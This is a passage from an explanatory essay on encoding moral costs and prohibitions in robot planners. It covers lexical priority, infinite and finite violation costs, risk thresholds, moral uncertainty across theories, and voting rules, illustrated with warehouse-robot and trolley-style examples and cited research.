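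### When a sufficient cost is enough

Some designers can reply that they set costs to prevent violations, not to measure how bad the violations are. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues mention a robot that buys things for its owner and should never decide to steal them. Its designer only needs to make the cost of theft high enough that the robot always pays.

This reply is right if there is only one kind of violation and a plan without violations is always available and wanted. Every cost above the threshold then leads to the same plan, so a more accurate figure for the badness of theft would not change what the robot does. The designer can also recalculate the cost for each new building, or base it on the longest detour the robot could face anywhere it will work.

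The conditions fail when the robot must choose between two violations, as with the push and the fire exit, or when every plan involves a violation and it must decide how much effort to spend on reducing the number. Different sufficient costs then lead to different plans, and the ratios between them start to matter. This would happen to the shopping robot if its owner urgently needed medicine and the card reader were broken. A cost chosen to prevent every ordinary theft might make the robot leave without the medicine, and the calculation of that cost did not include such a case.

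A designer who relies on sufficiency should therefore record where each cost came from. An engineer who later reads "13, because the longest detour in this building is 12 moves" will know to recalculate the number if the racks move, and not to use it to decide whether a push is worse than a blocked exit.

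## Prohibitions and priorities that no finite cost should override

Some people refuse to put a number on a violation even after a designer has tried every follow-up question. Suppose the warehouse supervisor accepts a cost of 5 moves for a push, but says the robot must never run over a worker to finish faster. The designer sets the cost of running someone over at 10,000 moves, far more than any detour in the building would take.

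On an ordinary night, the robot will do what she wants. But the total-cost formula would still allow it to run a worker over to save 10,001 moves, or to avoid 2,001 pushes, which cost 10,005. Raising the cost of running a worker over to a million moves makes such cases rarer but does not rule them out.

Absolutism is the view that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives as examples Immanuel Kant's view that people must always keep their promises and Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. A designer who wants such a prohibition can use a hard constraint, an infinite cost, lexical priority or a very large finite cost. If the robot knows what each plan will do and at least one plan involves no violation, all four methods normally select the lowest-cost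 plan without a violation. They differ when every plan involves a violation or when the robot is unsure what will happen.

### When every plan breaks the rule

Suppose a loaded robot loses its brakes on a ramp. If it steers left, it will injure one worker and destroy stock worth 400 moves. If it steers right, it will injure three workers and destroy stock worth 20 moves. If it goes straight, it will injure five workers and damage nothing.

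| Method | Left | Right | Straight on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | None |
| Infinite cost | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | Any of the three |
| Lexical priority | 1 injury, then 400 | 3 injuries, then 20 | 5 injuries, then 0 | Left |
| Cost of 10,000 per injury | 10,400 | 30,020 | 50,000 | Left |

With the hard constraint, the planner returns no plan, so the robot probably rolls straight on and injures five people. Doing nothing was harmless for Jones and Wray's robot, which stayed where it was when it found no permitted route, but it isn't always safe. A designer who uses a hard constraint therefore has to specify what happens when the constraint rules out every plan. Relaxing the constraint one person at a time, as Jones and Wray did, gives the same choice here as lexical priority.

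With an infinite cost, all three totals are equal, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines how many people get hurt. Lexical priority and the large finite cost both select the left turn. They would select different turns only if the stock destroyed by steering left were worth over 20,000 moves more than the stock destroyed by steering right. The finite cost would then select the right turn, injuring two more people to save the stock.

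*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque et al., 2019) describes a planner with lexical priority. Each rule has a weight and a priority level. The planner uses the weights to trade off rules on the same level, but no gain on a lower level can justify a loss on a higher one. In the paper's example, a robot is sent to a shop for a pair of glasses and a watch but can afford only one of them. The rule against leaving with unpaid goods has a higher priority than the rule to bring everything back, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch. Nobody has to decide how many missing items are as bad as a theft. If asked why it didn't bring both, the robot can answer that doing so would have broken a more important rule.

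Lexical priority conflicts with the continuity condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Consider an ordinary patrol, one with 1,000 extra moves, and one on which the robot runs over and kills someone. The second ranks between the other two, so continuity requires some lottery between the first and third to be exactly as good as the second. But if avoiding the death has lexical priority, any chance of it makes the lottery worse than 1,000 extra moves. Expected cost therefore cannot represent this ranking if each outcome gets a single number. The planner has to keep separate totals for expected deaths and expected moves, and compare moves only when deaths are tied.

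### Infinite costs and small risks

One way to try to express an absolute prohibition as a number is to give the forbidden act an infinite cost. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney, 2018) discusses a model by Colyvan, Cox and Steele in which a forbidden act has a utility of −∞, an obligatory act +∞, and everything else a finite utility.

The trouble starts when the robot is unsure what will happen and has to use expected costs, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite:

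0.000001 × ∞ = 1 × ∞ = ∞

If running someone over has infinite cost, a route with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so has the same expected cost as one that is certain to. In a building with people in it, every route carries some such risk, so every route has infinite expected cost and the planner cannot rank them. If fulfilling a duty also has infinite value, an act with some chance of fulfilling one duty and some chance of violating another has an expected value of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Tarsney calls this problem "Pascalian paralysis".

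One response is to insist that a rational agent never assigns a positive probability to an infinitely bad outcome. Tarsney finds this implausible. On this view, the robot would have to be certain that nobody will step out from behind a shelf.

Lexical priority can distinguish a small risk from a certainty because it compares the expected number of violations first. But two routes almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the time a route takes hardly ever affects the choice. The robot will take 5,000 extra moves to reduce a risk from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million, and if staying in its charging station carries no risk, it will never leave. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, acknowledges that under such a rule the slightest chance of doing right outweighs the certainty of doing good.

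Very large finite costs cause a milder version of this problem. If running someone over costs a billion moves, a one-in-a-million risk adds 1,000 moves to a route. Most of the robot's choices then depend on risks too small for the designer to estimate reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats the dominance of tiny probabilities with enormous stakes as a problem for both consequentialists and their opponents.

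The designer could tell the planner to ignore any risk below, say, 1 in 1,000. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even very remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally. For one thing, the result depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose the robot crosses ten corridors, each with a 1-in-2,000 risk of running someone over. If the planner assesses each corridor separately, it ignores the risk every time, even though the risk for the whole patrol is about 1 in 200, which is above the threshold.

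### Weights that imitate a ranking

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, use finite weights that are so far apart that they work almost like a ranking. They list norms in order of importance and give an agent's behaviour a score from 0 to 1 on each, where 1 means full compliance. An agent that breaks a simple prohibition in 3% of its runs scores 0.97 on it. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the formula for every other norm is:

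weight = (sum of all lower weights + 1) ÷ β

Here β is the resolution, the smallest difference in a score that the designer considers significant. If β is 0.01, the first three weights from the bottom up are:

- 1
- (1 + 1) ÷ 0.01 = 200
- (1 + 200 + 1) ÷ 0.01 = 20,200

An improvement of 0.01 on the highest of these norms is then worth 202 points, more than the 201 points for going from complete failure to full compliance on both lower norms.

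Weights stop imitating a strict ranking when the differences are smaller. Suppose two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and the agent can go from 0 to 1 on the lower norm by accepting an added risk p of breaking the higher one. It gains 1 point and loses an expected 200 × p, so the exchange is a net gain whenever p is below 1/200, or 0.5%. An agent that accepts an added risk of 0.4% on each of 1,000 patrols will break the higher norm four more times on average than an agent that follows a strict ranking, which would refuse every one of these exchanges.

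A smaller β lowers this limit, but never to zero, and makes the weights grow faster. The longest list in MoralityGym has seven norms, and with β at 0.01 the top weight would be about 2.1 trillion. Neural-network software often uses 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. At that precision, adding 1 to a total of that size changes nothing, so the lowest norm would have no effect.

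### Testing the ranking in MoralityGym

One of Rosen and colleagues' dilemmas shows how the weights on the norms affect an agent's overall score. A trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever that sends the trolley towards three other people, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander and saves the five. One norm forbids personally harming someone, and the other requires as few deaths as possible. The overall score is the weighted average of the agent's scores on the two norms.

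| Choice | Score on personal harm | Score on deaths | Overall, if personal harm ranks first | Overall, if deaths rank first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

If personal harm ranks first, pulling the lever is the best choice. It saves two lives but scores only 0.002 more than doing nothing. With weights this far apart, a high overall score shows little more than that the agent complied with the top norm.

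MoralityGym contains 98 such dilemmas, each set on a small grid with trolleys, levers and a goal square. The potential victims are humans, animals and robots. The agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 if it is harmed, and loses a little for every step. The program records a moral cost separately from these points, so an agent can do well at the task while breaking every norm.

Rosen and colleagues used four rankings of norms. The simplest puts avoiding harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. Another adds harm to the agent itself. The other two also forbid personally harming someone, and for each kind of victim they rank this prohibition above reducing the number harmed.

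They trained a plain agent on the task reward alone, and a penalty-trained agent on the task reward minus 50 times the moral cost. Both used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Two further agents had to keep the moral cost at or below a limit of zero, one of them by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training. The last agent chose its actions at random. These are some of the average scores:

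| Scenario | Penalty-trained | Plain | Lagrange multiplier | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push someone, pull a lever or sacrifice itself | 0.996 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.955 |
| Push someone or sacrifice itself | 0.977 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.818 |
| Standard lever dilemma | 0.935 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.297 |
| More complex lever dilemma (Switch7) | 0.786 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.051 |

The penalty-trained agent had the highest score in all 14 combinations of ranking and scenario that Rosen and colleagues report. They single out the first row, where it scored 0.996 and the plain agent 0.192, a gap of 0.804. The random agent, which had learned nothing, scored 0.955, only 0.041 below the penalty-trained agent and 0.763 above the plain one. Most of the gap therefore comes from the harm the plain agent learned to do rather than from moral skill in the penalty-trained agent.

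The random agent probably did well because the top norm in that scenario forbids personally harming a human, and random movement rarely pushes someone in front of a trolley. The plain agent had been trained to avoid being hit, and Rosen and colleagues found that it tended to protect itself while doing worse on the norms about humans. The plain agent scored below the random agent in 12 of the 14 combinations. The lever dilemmas are better evidence for the penalty, because a random agent rarely scores well there.

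The ranking also doesn't include the task. The software can scale the moral cost to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the penalty-trained agent loses 50 points for breaking every norm, half of what it gets for reaching the goal, so it would still gain by breaking them all if that were the only way to reach the goal. The designer still has to choose the multiplier of 50, which is an ordinary violation cost.

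### Absolute prohibitions under risk

The resolution β determines how small a risk has to be before a gain on a lower norm can outweigh it. Absolutists face a similar question when they are unsure whether an act is of the forbidden kind, which Jackson and Smith (2006) discuss in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You believe that you ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims, but that you must never kill an innocent person. You can't tell whether the skiers know they are endangering anyone.

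An absolutist could forbid any act that might violate a prohibition, such as the one against killing an innocent person. Huemer objects that this forbids far too much. Almost anything you do might, for example, break a promise you have forgotten. The absolutist could instead forbid only acts that are certain to violate the prohibition, but almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply. The remaining option is to forbid an act, whatever its benefits, when its probability of violating the prohibition exceeds some threshold.

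Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Each shot is below the threshold, so each is permitted whether or not you fire the other. But the chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is

1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 15.4%

Shooting both is therefore forbidden, even though each shot is permitted. A planner with this threshold would approve both shots if it evaluated them one at a time, but reject them if it evaluated the whole plan.

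Huemer shows that the problem affects every theory with lexical priority, including the common reading of Mill on higher and lower pleasures. He argues from a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases where each act is right only without the other, such as when cutting either the red or the blue wire defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off.

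An absolutist can reply that the second shot is not independent of the first, because together they take the total risk over the threshold. Huemer answers that this reasoning would require closing the criminal courts, because even if each conviction carries only a tiny risk of punishing someone innocent, the total risk over millions of trials will exceed any reasonable threshold.

The same would happen to a patrol robot. If each patrol has a 1-in-10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone, the chance of at least one injury passes 10% after 1,054 patrols. A robot that patrols once a night would have to stop within three years. If the risks from other robots count too, a fleet of 100 would have to stop after 11 nights. If each robot's risk is counted separately, the company can replace the old robot with an identical new one and start again from zero.

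### Replies to the problem of combined risks

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* that a threshold can avoid the contradiction if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces an 8% chance of being wrongly killed whether you shoot one or both, so neither has a stronger objection when you shoot both.

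Huemer objects that this kind of view ignores how many people an act will harm. He imagines a soldier who can end a war in one of three ways, under a rule with a 10% risk threshold. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent civilians. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, which is certain to kill a million innocent people. The rule forbids only the first option, because the other two expose no individual to a risk above 10%. A planner could systematically exploit this loophole by choosing victims at random from a larger group, which lowers the risk to each person without reducing the number harmed.

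Tarsney addresses a different complaint, that any probability threshold is arbitrary. He derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. In his example, you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise is better than any outcome in which you made no promise, and breaking a promise is worse than any such outcome. If you made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

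| Chance that you promised | Option | Chance of a value of at least 5 | Chance of a value of at least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Paint | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | Go to the game | 50% | 50% |
| 49% | Paint | 100% | 49% |
| 49% | Go to the game | 51% | 51% |

Painting dominates the game at 50%, so you should paint. It no longer dominates at 49%, because the game then has a better chance of reaching 20. The structure of the choice therefore sets the threshold at 50%. The threshold falls to 40% if there is also a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and the game will be worth −10.

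Tarsney admits that such thresholds seem far too lenient for serious wrongs. A judge, for example, should not punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney allows for stricter principles in addition to this one, and a designer would need them.

For the skiers, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and not judging the combination. If you could shoot the skiers separately, you are still making two choices when you hit both with one bullet. But if a single bullet through both is the only shot available, you have one choice, and its full risk of 15.4% counts. So with a threshold of 10%, you may shoot both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney accepts this odd result as a drawback of his view.

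Lee-Stronach proves that absolutist theories that judge an act only by its own features cannot give adequate verdicts on risk. Such theories also fail when every option is over the threshold, as in the ramp example, because they forbid the less wrongful option along with the more wrongful one. He finds two rules that do better by comparing the options. One is the lexicographic rule, which has the drawback already described. The other caps the value of benefits from wrongdoing.

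Suppose a certain wrongful killing counts as 100, and the total benefits of risking such killings can approach 80 but never reach it. No benefit can then justify a certain killing. But a 50% risk of killing counts as 50, so a benefit worth 60 outweighs it. If two such acts are available, either is worthwhile alone, but the second is no longer worthwhile once you have done the first, because together the risks count as 100 and the benefits as less than 80. These verdicts are consistent, but they give less weight to the people saved by the second act than to those saved by the first.

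Lee-Stronach recognises that this needs justification, and answers that the moral value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. In an earlier paper, *Axiological absolutism and risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach also argue that absolutists can use ordinary expected utility theory. Their example of an absolutist claim is that saving a life is better than sparing any number of people a mild headache.

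Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weights. If a violation that is certain to occur has a finite weight W, then one with probability p has a weight of p × W. Suppose killing an innocent skier is as bad as W ordinary deaths. Each shot then has a weight of 0.08 × W and saves ten people, so it is justified if W is below 125. Both shots together have a weight of 0.16 × W and save 20 people, so they are justified under the same condition.

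This W is a violation cost. Tarsney thinks that finite values give up most of what makes an absolutist theory distinctive. But consistency is a strong reason for a planner to use them, because it has to add up the risks of hundreds of actions, and its evaluation of a plan shouldn't depend on how the plan is divided into actions.

### Threshold deontology

Many people who reject utilitarianism still think that a moral constraint may be broken when enough is at stake, a position called threshold deontology. On this view, it may be wrong to kill one innocent person to save five but permissible to kill one to save a million. Huemer notes that even Nozick, who treated rights as side constraints, came close in a footnote to making an exception.

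The extra cost for killings by the agent itself, equal to ten deaths in the earlier example, has a similar effect. But a constraint can also be absolute below a threshold, with only the consequences mattering above it.

Suppose the switch is at 1,000 lives. The agent may not kill even one person to save 999, but may kill 900 to save 1,000, because the constraint no longer applies and 900 deaths are fewer than 1,000. With the extra cost, each killing counts as 11 deaths, so killing 900 people is justified only if it saves more than 9,900.

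Critics object that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney asks how a 27% chance of breaking a promise could be perfectly acceptable and a 28% chance strictly forbidden. It is just as hard to explain why a constraint should stop applying when 1,000 lives are at stake but not when 990 are. A defender can answer that the threshold is vague, like the boundary of baldness, and that a precise number is only a practical substitute for it.

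This answer works better for an extra cost than for a switch. An extra cost that is slightly too low makes the planner choose wrongly only when the two plans are almost equally good, but a switch that is slightly too low may make it kill 900 people when it should have killed nobody.

In either form, the designer has to calibrate the threshold, and can use the same methods as for eliciting violation costs. A designer can ask how many lives would have to be at stake before an act became acceptable, and how likely the rescue would have to be. *Trolley Problems Reimagined* (Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues) argues that the usual experiments, which compare one certain death with five certain rescues, oversimplify people's moral views. It considers how judgements depend on the ratio of lives saved to lives lost and on the risks involved. If people care about the ratio, a fixed number of lives is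 the wrong kind of threshold, and an extra cost per killing is closer to their view.

A utilitarian might still prefer a hard constraint with no threshold if the robot is unreliable. Suppose running over a worker would save ten others once in a million patrols, but a faulty sensor falsely reports such an emergency once in 10,000 patrols. Over a million patrols, a robot that acts on these reports will kill one worker to save ten and about 100 workers for nothing, while a robot with a hard constraint will let the ten die and kill nobody. A planner that accounted for this error rate would also avoid running anyone over, because each report would have only about a 1-in-101 chance of being true, so acting on it would kill one worker to save an average of 0.1. But a designer is unlikely to know how often the robot will falsely report a kind of emergency that has never happened.

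## Choosing a plan when the costs are uncertain

Finite costs let a planner add up risks consistently, but a designer may know those costs only roughly. The supervisor's answers put the cost of a push, c, between 4 and 9 moves. Suppose accident records suggest that pushes do less harm than she thinks, so the designer widens the range to between 1 and 9. The robot still has to follow one plan tonight.

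### Checking whether the uncertainty matters

Sensitivity analysis means varying an uncertain number to see whether the result changes. Among the four patrols from the earlier example, the planner switches from A (10 moves, 3 pushes) to B (14 moves, 1 push) at c = 2, and from B to C (20 moves, no pushes) at c = 6. If neither break-even cost lies inside the designer's range, as with the earlier range from 3 to 5, the same plan has the lowest cost throughout. The lowest-cost plan changes once in the range from 4 to 9 and twice in the range from 1 to 9.

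A designer can check this without listing the plans. The values of c at which a given plan has the lowest cost form a single interval, so if the planner returns the same plan at both ends of the range, it has the lowest cost throughout the range.

With several uncertain costs, the designer has to run the planner on every combination of lowest and highest values. If the cost of a push is between 3 and 5 moves and the cost of a blocked fire exit is between 120 and 240, there are four combinations. A plan that has the lowest total cost in all four also has the lowest total cost for every pair of values within the ranges. The number of combinations doubles with each additional uncertain cost, so ten uncertain costs need 1,024 runs.

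### Regret and averages

When the best plan depends on c, the designer needs a rule for choosing. A plan's regret at a given value of c is how much more it costs than the best plan at that value. The minimax regret rule selects the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Plan | Total at c = 1 | Total at c = 9 | Regret at c = 1 | Regret at c = 9 | Largest regret | Total at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
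| A | 13 | 37 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 25 |
| B | 15 | 23 | 2 | 3 | **3** | **19** |
| C | 20 | 20 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 20 |
| D | 15 | 31 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 23 |

The rule selects B, which is never more than 3 moves worse than the best plan. A plan's regret is always largest at one end of the range of c, so only the two ends need checking. This is because each plan's total rises at a constant rate as c increases, while the lowest available total rises more and more slowly.

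Minimax regret requires no probabilities, but its choice can, oddly, change when a plan that it doesn't select becomes available. Suppose c ranges from 4 to 12. C's largest regret is then 2 and B's is 6, so the rule selects C. Unlocking a door then makes a fifth patrol possible, with 5 moves and 2 pushes. It costs only 13 at c = 4, which raises C's largest regret to 7, while B's stays at 6. The new patrol's largest regret is 9, so the rule now selects B.

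A designer who can assign probabilities to the values of c can minimise expected cost instead. For a plan with task cost t and v violations, this is

expected total = t + v × (mean of c)

Only the mean matters, so the designer can enter it as c and run the planner once. With a mean of 5, expected cost also selects B, as the last column shows. If the designer instead uses the supervisor's range of 4 to 9 and treats all values as equally likely, the mean is 6.5 and expected cost selects C. Minimax regret also selects C over this range, because C's largest regret is 2 and B's is 3.

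### When an extreme value decides

Suppose the designer is 99% confident that c is 1 and gives a 1% chance to its being 1,000. The mean is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99

This is above 6, so the planner selects C, although the designer is 99% confident that A is the best plan.

Choosing by average cost can be sensible. Picking C over A wastes 7 moves if c is 1, but saves 2,990 if c is 1,000. People accept a similar trade when they buy fire insurance. If one worker in 100 has brittle bones and a push would injure that worker badly, the average also correctly represents the harm of pushing a worker chosen at random.

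It is harder to defend if the 1% represents a moral opinion that the designer finds very implausible. Any figure above 501 would have led to the same plan, and an opinion with a credence (degree of belief) of one in a million would determine the plan if its figure were a little over 5 million. The designer would also need to state the credence precisely. With the extreme figure at 1,000, the planner selects C if the credence is above about 0.5% and B or A if it is lower, but few people can say whether their credence in an opinion is 0.4% or 0.6%.

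Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, study this kind of domination using a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. One person is certainly in the right room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left room. A utilitarian theory gives the left room −1 and the right room −2, since going left saves two people on average. A deontological theory requires the robot to save the person known to be in danger and gives the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The robot has 99% credence in the utilitarian theory, but the averages weighted by credence are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room.

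An aggregation rule is fanatical if adding suitable theories with a low total credence can determine the ranking of an agent's actions, whatever theories the agent already holds. Averaging is provably fanatical however low that credence is, and so is choosing the action whose worst evaluation is least bad. Taking the median is never fanatical. A trimmed mean limits the problem by discarding the highest and lowest evaluations, up to a set share of the credence at each end, before averaging. If it trims 10% at each end, theories with a total credence of 10% or less cannot determine the ranking in this way.

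With 99% credence that c is 1, the 1,000 has no effect on either alternative, and both select A. But it also has no effect on the median when the credences are 51% and 49%. The robot would then push three people to save 10 moves, despite a nearly even chance that each push is as bad as 1,000 wasted moves. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this loss of sensitivity to the stakes and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

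*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) points out that averaging over moral views has this problem because averaging over facts has it too. A designer who averages over accident risks but not over moral views therefore needs a reason to treat the two differently. One reason is that accident records can show whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, but there are no such records for moral views.

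### Uncertainty about which moral theory is right

Finding out how often pushes cause injuries would reduce one kind of uncertainty about c. It would not help with the storeroom promises, because there the designer is unsure which moral theory is right. In that case, c is 0 if only welfare matters and 60 if breaking a promise is wrong in itself.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) recommends maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option. For each option, the agent multiplies the choiceworthiness under each theory by its credence in that theory and adds the results. It then picks the option with the highest sum. If the designer has 80% credence that only welfare matters and 20% credence that breaking a promise is as bad as 60 moves, the expected cost of breaking a promise is 12 moves. If breaking the promise harms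 no one, the robot then does so only to save more than 12 moves.

A rival view, "My Favourite Theory", is that the agent should follow whichever theory it finds most plausible. On this view, the robot would break the promise to save a single move. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue against this view and for taking the average whenever possible. Others doubt that moral uncertainty should affect what an agent ought to do at all. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes this dispute.

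Averaging requires the theories to share a scale, and stating all costs in moves does not guarantee that they do. Suppose the designer divides their credence equally between two theories. A push is as bad as 1 wasted move on the first theory and 9 on the second. If the theories agree on how bad a wasted move is, the average cost of a push is 5 moves and the planner selects B. But with the same ratios and credences, the theories might instead agree on how bad a push is and disagree about moves. A move is then as bad as 1 push on the first theory and 1/9 of a push on the second, which averages 5/9. A push is therefore worth 9/5 = 1.8 moves, and the planner selects A.

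The firefighting robot's choice depends on the scale of the deontological figures in the same way. If we divide both by 100, the averages become −1.99 for the left room and −2.08 for the right, so the robot goes left.

Tarsney argues that precise comparisons are often possible between theories that share enough principles. For example, if two theories agree about the value of everyone's time and disagree only about whether breaking a promise adds a further wrong, their shared view of time provides a scale for comparing them. This approach doesn't help with a theory that gives no weight to the robot's efficiency.

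Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, propose that an agent's credence in a theory should also depend on the situation. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many people will need if a military blockade continues. The robot has too little time to reliably predict whether the blockade will continue, so Szabo and Modgil reduce its credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates saving the insulin, but not the patient.

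Using different credences for different actions can produce odd results. Suppose one theory gives action X a value of 10 and action Y a value of 9, and another gives them 2 and 1. X is better under both theories. But if the agent's credences in the two theories are 10% and 90% when evaluating X, and 50% each when evaluating Y, then X scores 2.8 and Y scores 5, so the agent chooses Y. Szabo and Modgil accept such reversals and compare them to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

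A utilitarian can deal with a poor forecast more simply, by assigning a higher probability to the blockade ending soon. This lowers the expected value of the stock of insulin, and the robot's credence in utilitarianism can stay the same. Changing that credence as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

### Giving each theory a vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, assume that some ethical theories can't be measured on a common scale. They propose that a theory's influence should depend only on the agent's credence in it, however large the numbers the theory assigns, and test two voting methods on small grid versions of the trolley problem.

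In Nash voting, a separate program represents each theory and learns to vote in that theory's interest. Each program has the same budget of votes to spend over a whole task, for or against the available actions. The agent multiplies the votes by its credence in each theory and performs the action with the highest total.

In the classic trolley problem, the theory with more credence always determined the choice, however many people were on the track. Each program had only one decision to vote on, so saving votes had no benefit. When there were two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the programs saved votes in the first if its stakes were low.

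Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version, the agent could push a man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. The utilitarian theory favoured pushing and the deontological theory favoured doing nothing. Diverting the trolley was a reasonable second choice for both, but the agent never did it, apart from minor irregularities.

The second method, variance voting, does not let the programs vote tactically. It takes each theory's actual values, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they are spread. Applying this to a single choice with ten people on the main track and equal credences gives the following votes:

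| Choice | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Average vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | **0.49** |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

The compromise wins, as it did in the experiments when the credences were similar. Ecoffet and Lehman average the spread over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory still has more influence in situations where the stakes are higher by its standards. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change its influence.

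Like minimax regret, variance voting is vulnerable to irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic trolley problem, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but its presence often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. In a single choice with ten people on the track, the utilitarian theory needs just over 50% credence to win without the doomsday action and about 77% with it. The doomsday action spreads out the utilitarian values so much that, after normalization, the difference between one death and ten nearly disappears.

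Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem limits how far anyone can improve on this. A voting rule that involves no chance, always follows unanimous preferences and isn't affected by irrelevant options must let a single voter decide everything. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that the best method depends on the theories and the task.

Methods that avoid a common scale have another weakness. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that they can lead to a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the agent takes seriously. Suppose an agent divides its credence equally among three theories and always does what most of them favour. It faces three decisions in which acting is a gain of 1 on two of the theories and a loss of 10 on the third, with the loss falling on a different theory each time. The agent acts all three times, and the total on each theory is 1 +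 1 − 10 = −8. An agent that compared the sizes of the gains and losses would have refused every time.

### Looking back from each outcome

Kolker and colleagues' planner, the source of the earlier example of Hal and the insulin, combines theories through hypothetical retrospection rather than by voting or averaging. In this procedure, which comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a person imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

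For every outcome of every plan, the planner constructs an argument that choosing the plan was right, then looks for objections to it. An outcome is open to objection under a theory if another plan could have led to an outcome the theory ranks higher, and that plan already had better prospects under the theory when the agent chose. The second condition rules out objections based only on bad luck. To calculate a plan's non-acceptability, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes open to objection under each theory, then adds these totals together. It selects the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

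In the simple version of the case, Kolker and colleagues use two theories of equal rank, utilitarianism and an absolute rule against stealing. If Hal waits, he has a 0.84 probability of dying. Taking the insulin has higher expected utility, so a utilitarian can object to every outcome in which he waits and dies. If he takes the insulin, every outcome involves theft, so there are grounds to object to all of them under the rule.

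| Plan | Expected cost, at 10 per death | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8.4 | **0.84** |
| Take the insulin | **5** | 1.0 |

The planner therefore selects waiting for Hal, although taking the insulin has the lower expected cost. The procedure does not require anyone to decide how many thefts are as bad as a death, but it also does not account for how much is at stake. If the stolen insulin were certain to keep both Hal and Carla alive, the two non-acceptability figures would not change, and Hal would still have to wait, with an 84% chance of dying.

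Kolker and colleagues ran their experiments on a more detailed version. The next delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin. He may get caught on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave money for her. When they treated Hal's welfare and Carla's as separate theories of equal rank, the planner chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the absolute rule raised the non-acceptability to 0.237, but the planner still chose stealing. When they replaced this rule with one that permits theft with compensation, Hal left the larger of two possible sums, and the non-acceptability was 0.147. If Carla's welfare ranked strictly above Hal's, he had to stay at home, because no risk to her was acceptable.

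The absolute rule probably had less effect here because it gives grounds for objection only in outcomes where Hal takes the insulin, and he seldom lives long enough to steal it. His expected score under the chosen plan is −8.93, so if a death still counts 10, he dies about nine times in ten.

The planner can also handle ordinary costs. It discards plans whose expected cost is over a budget, selects the least objectionable of the rest, and uses cost to break ties. With a budget of 20 moves and a norm against pushing, it would choose patrol C for any positive c. The designer then has to justify the budget instead of the value of c.

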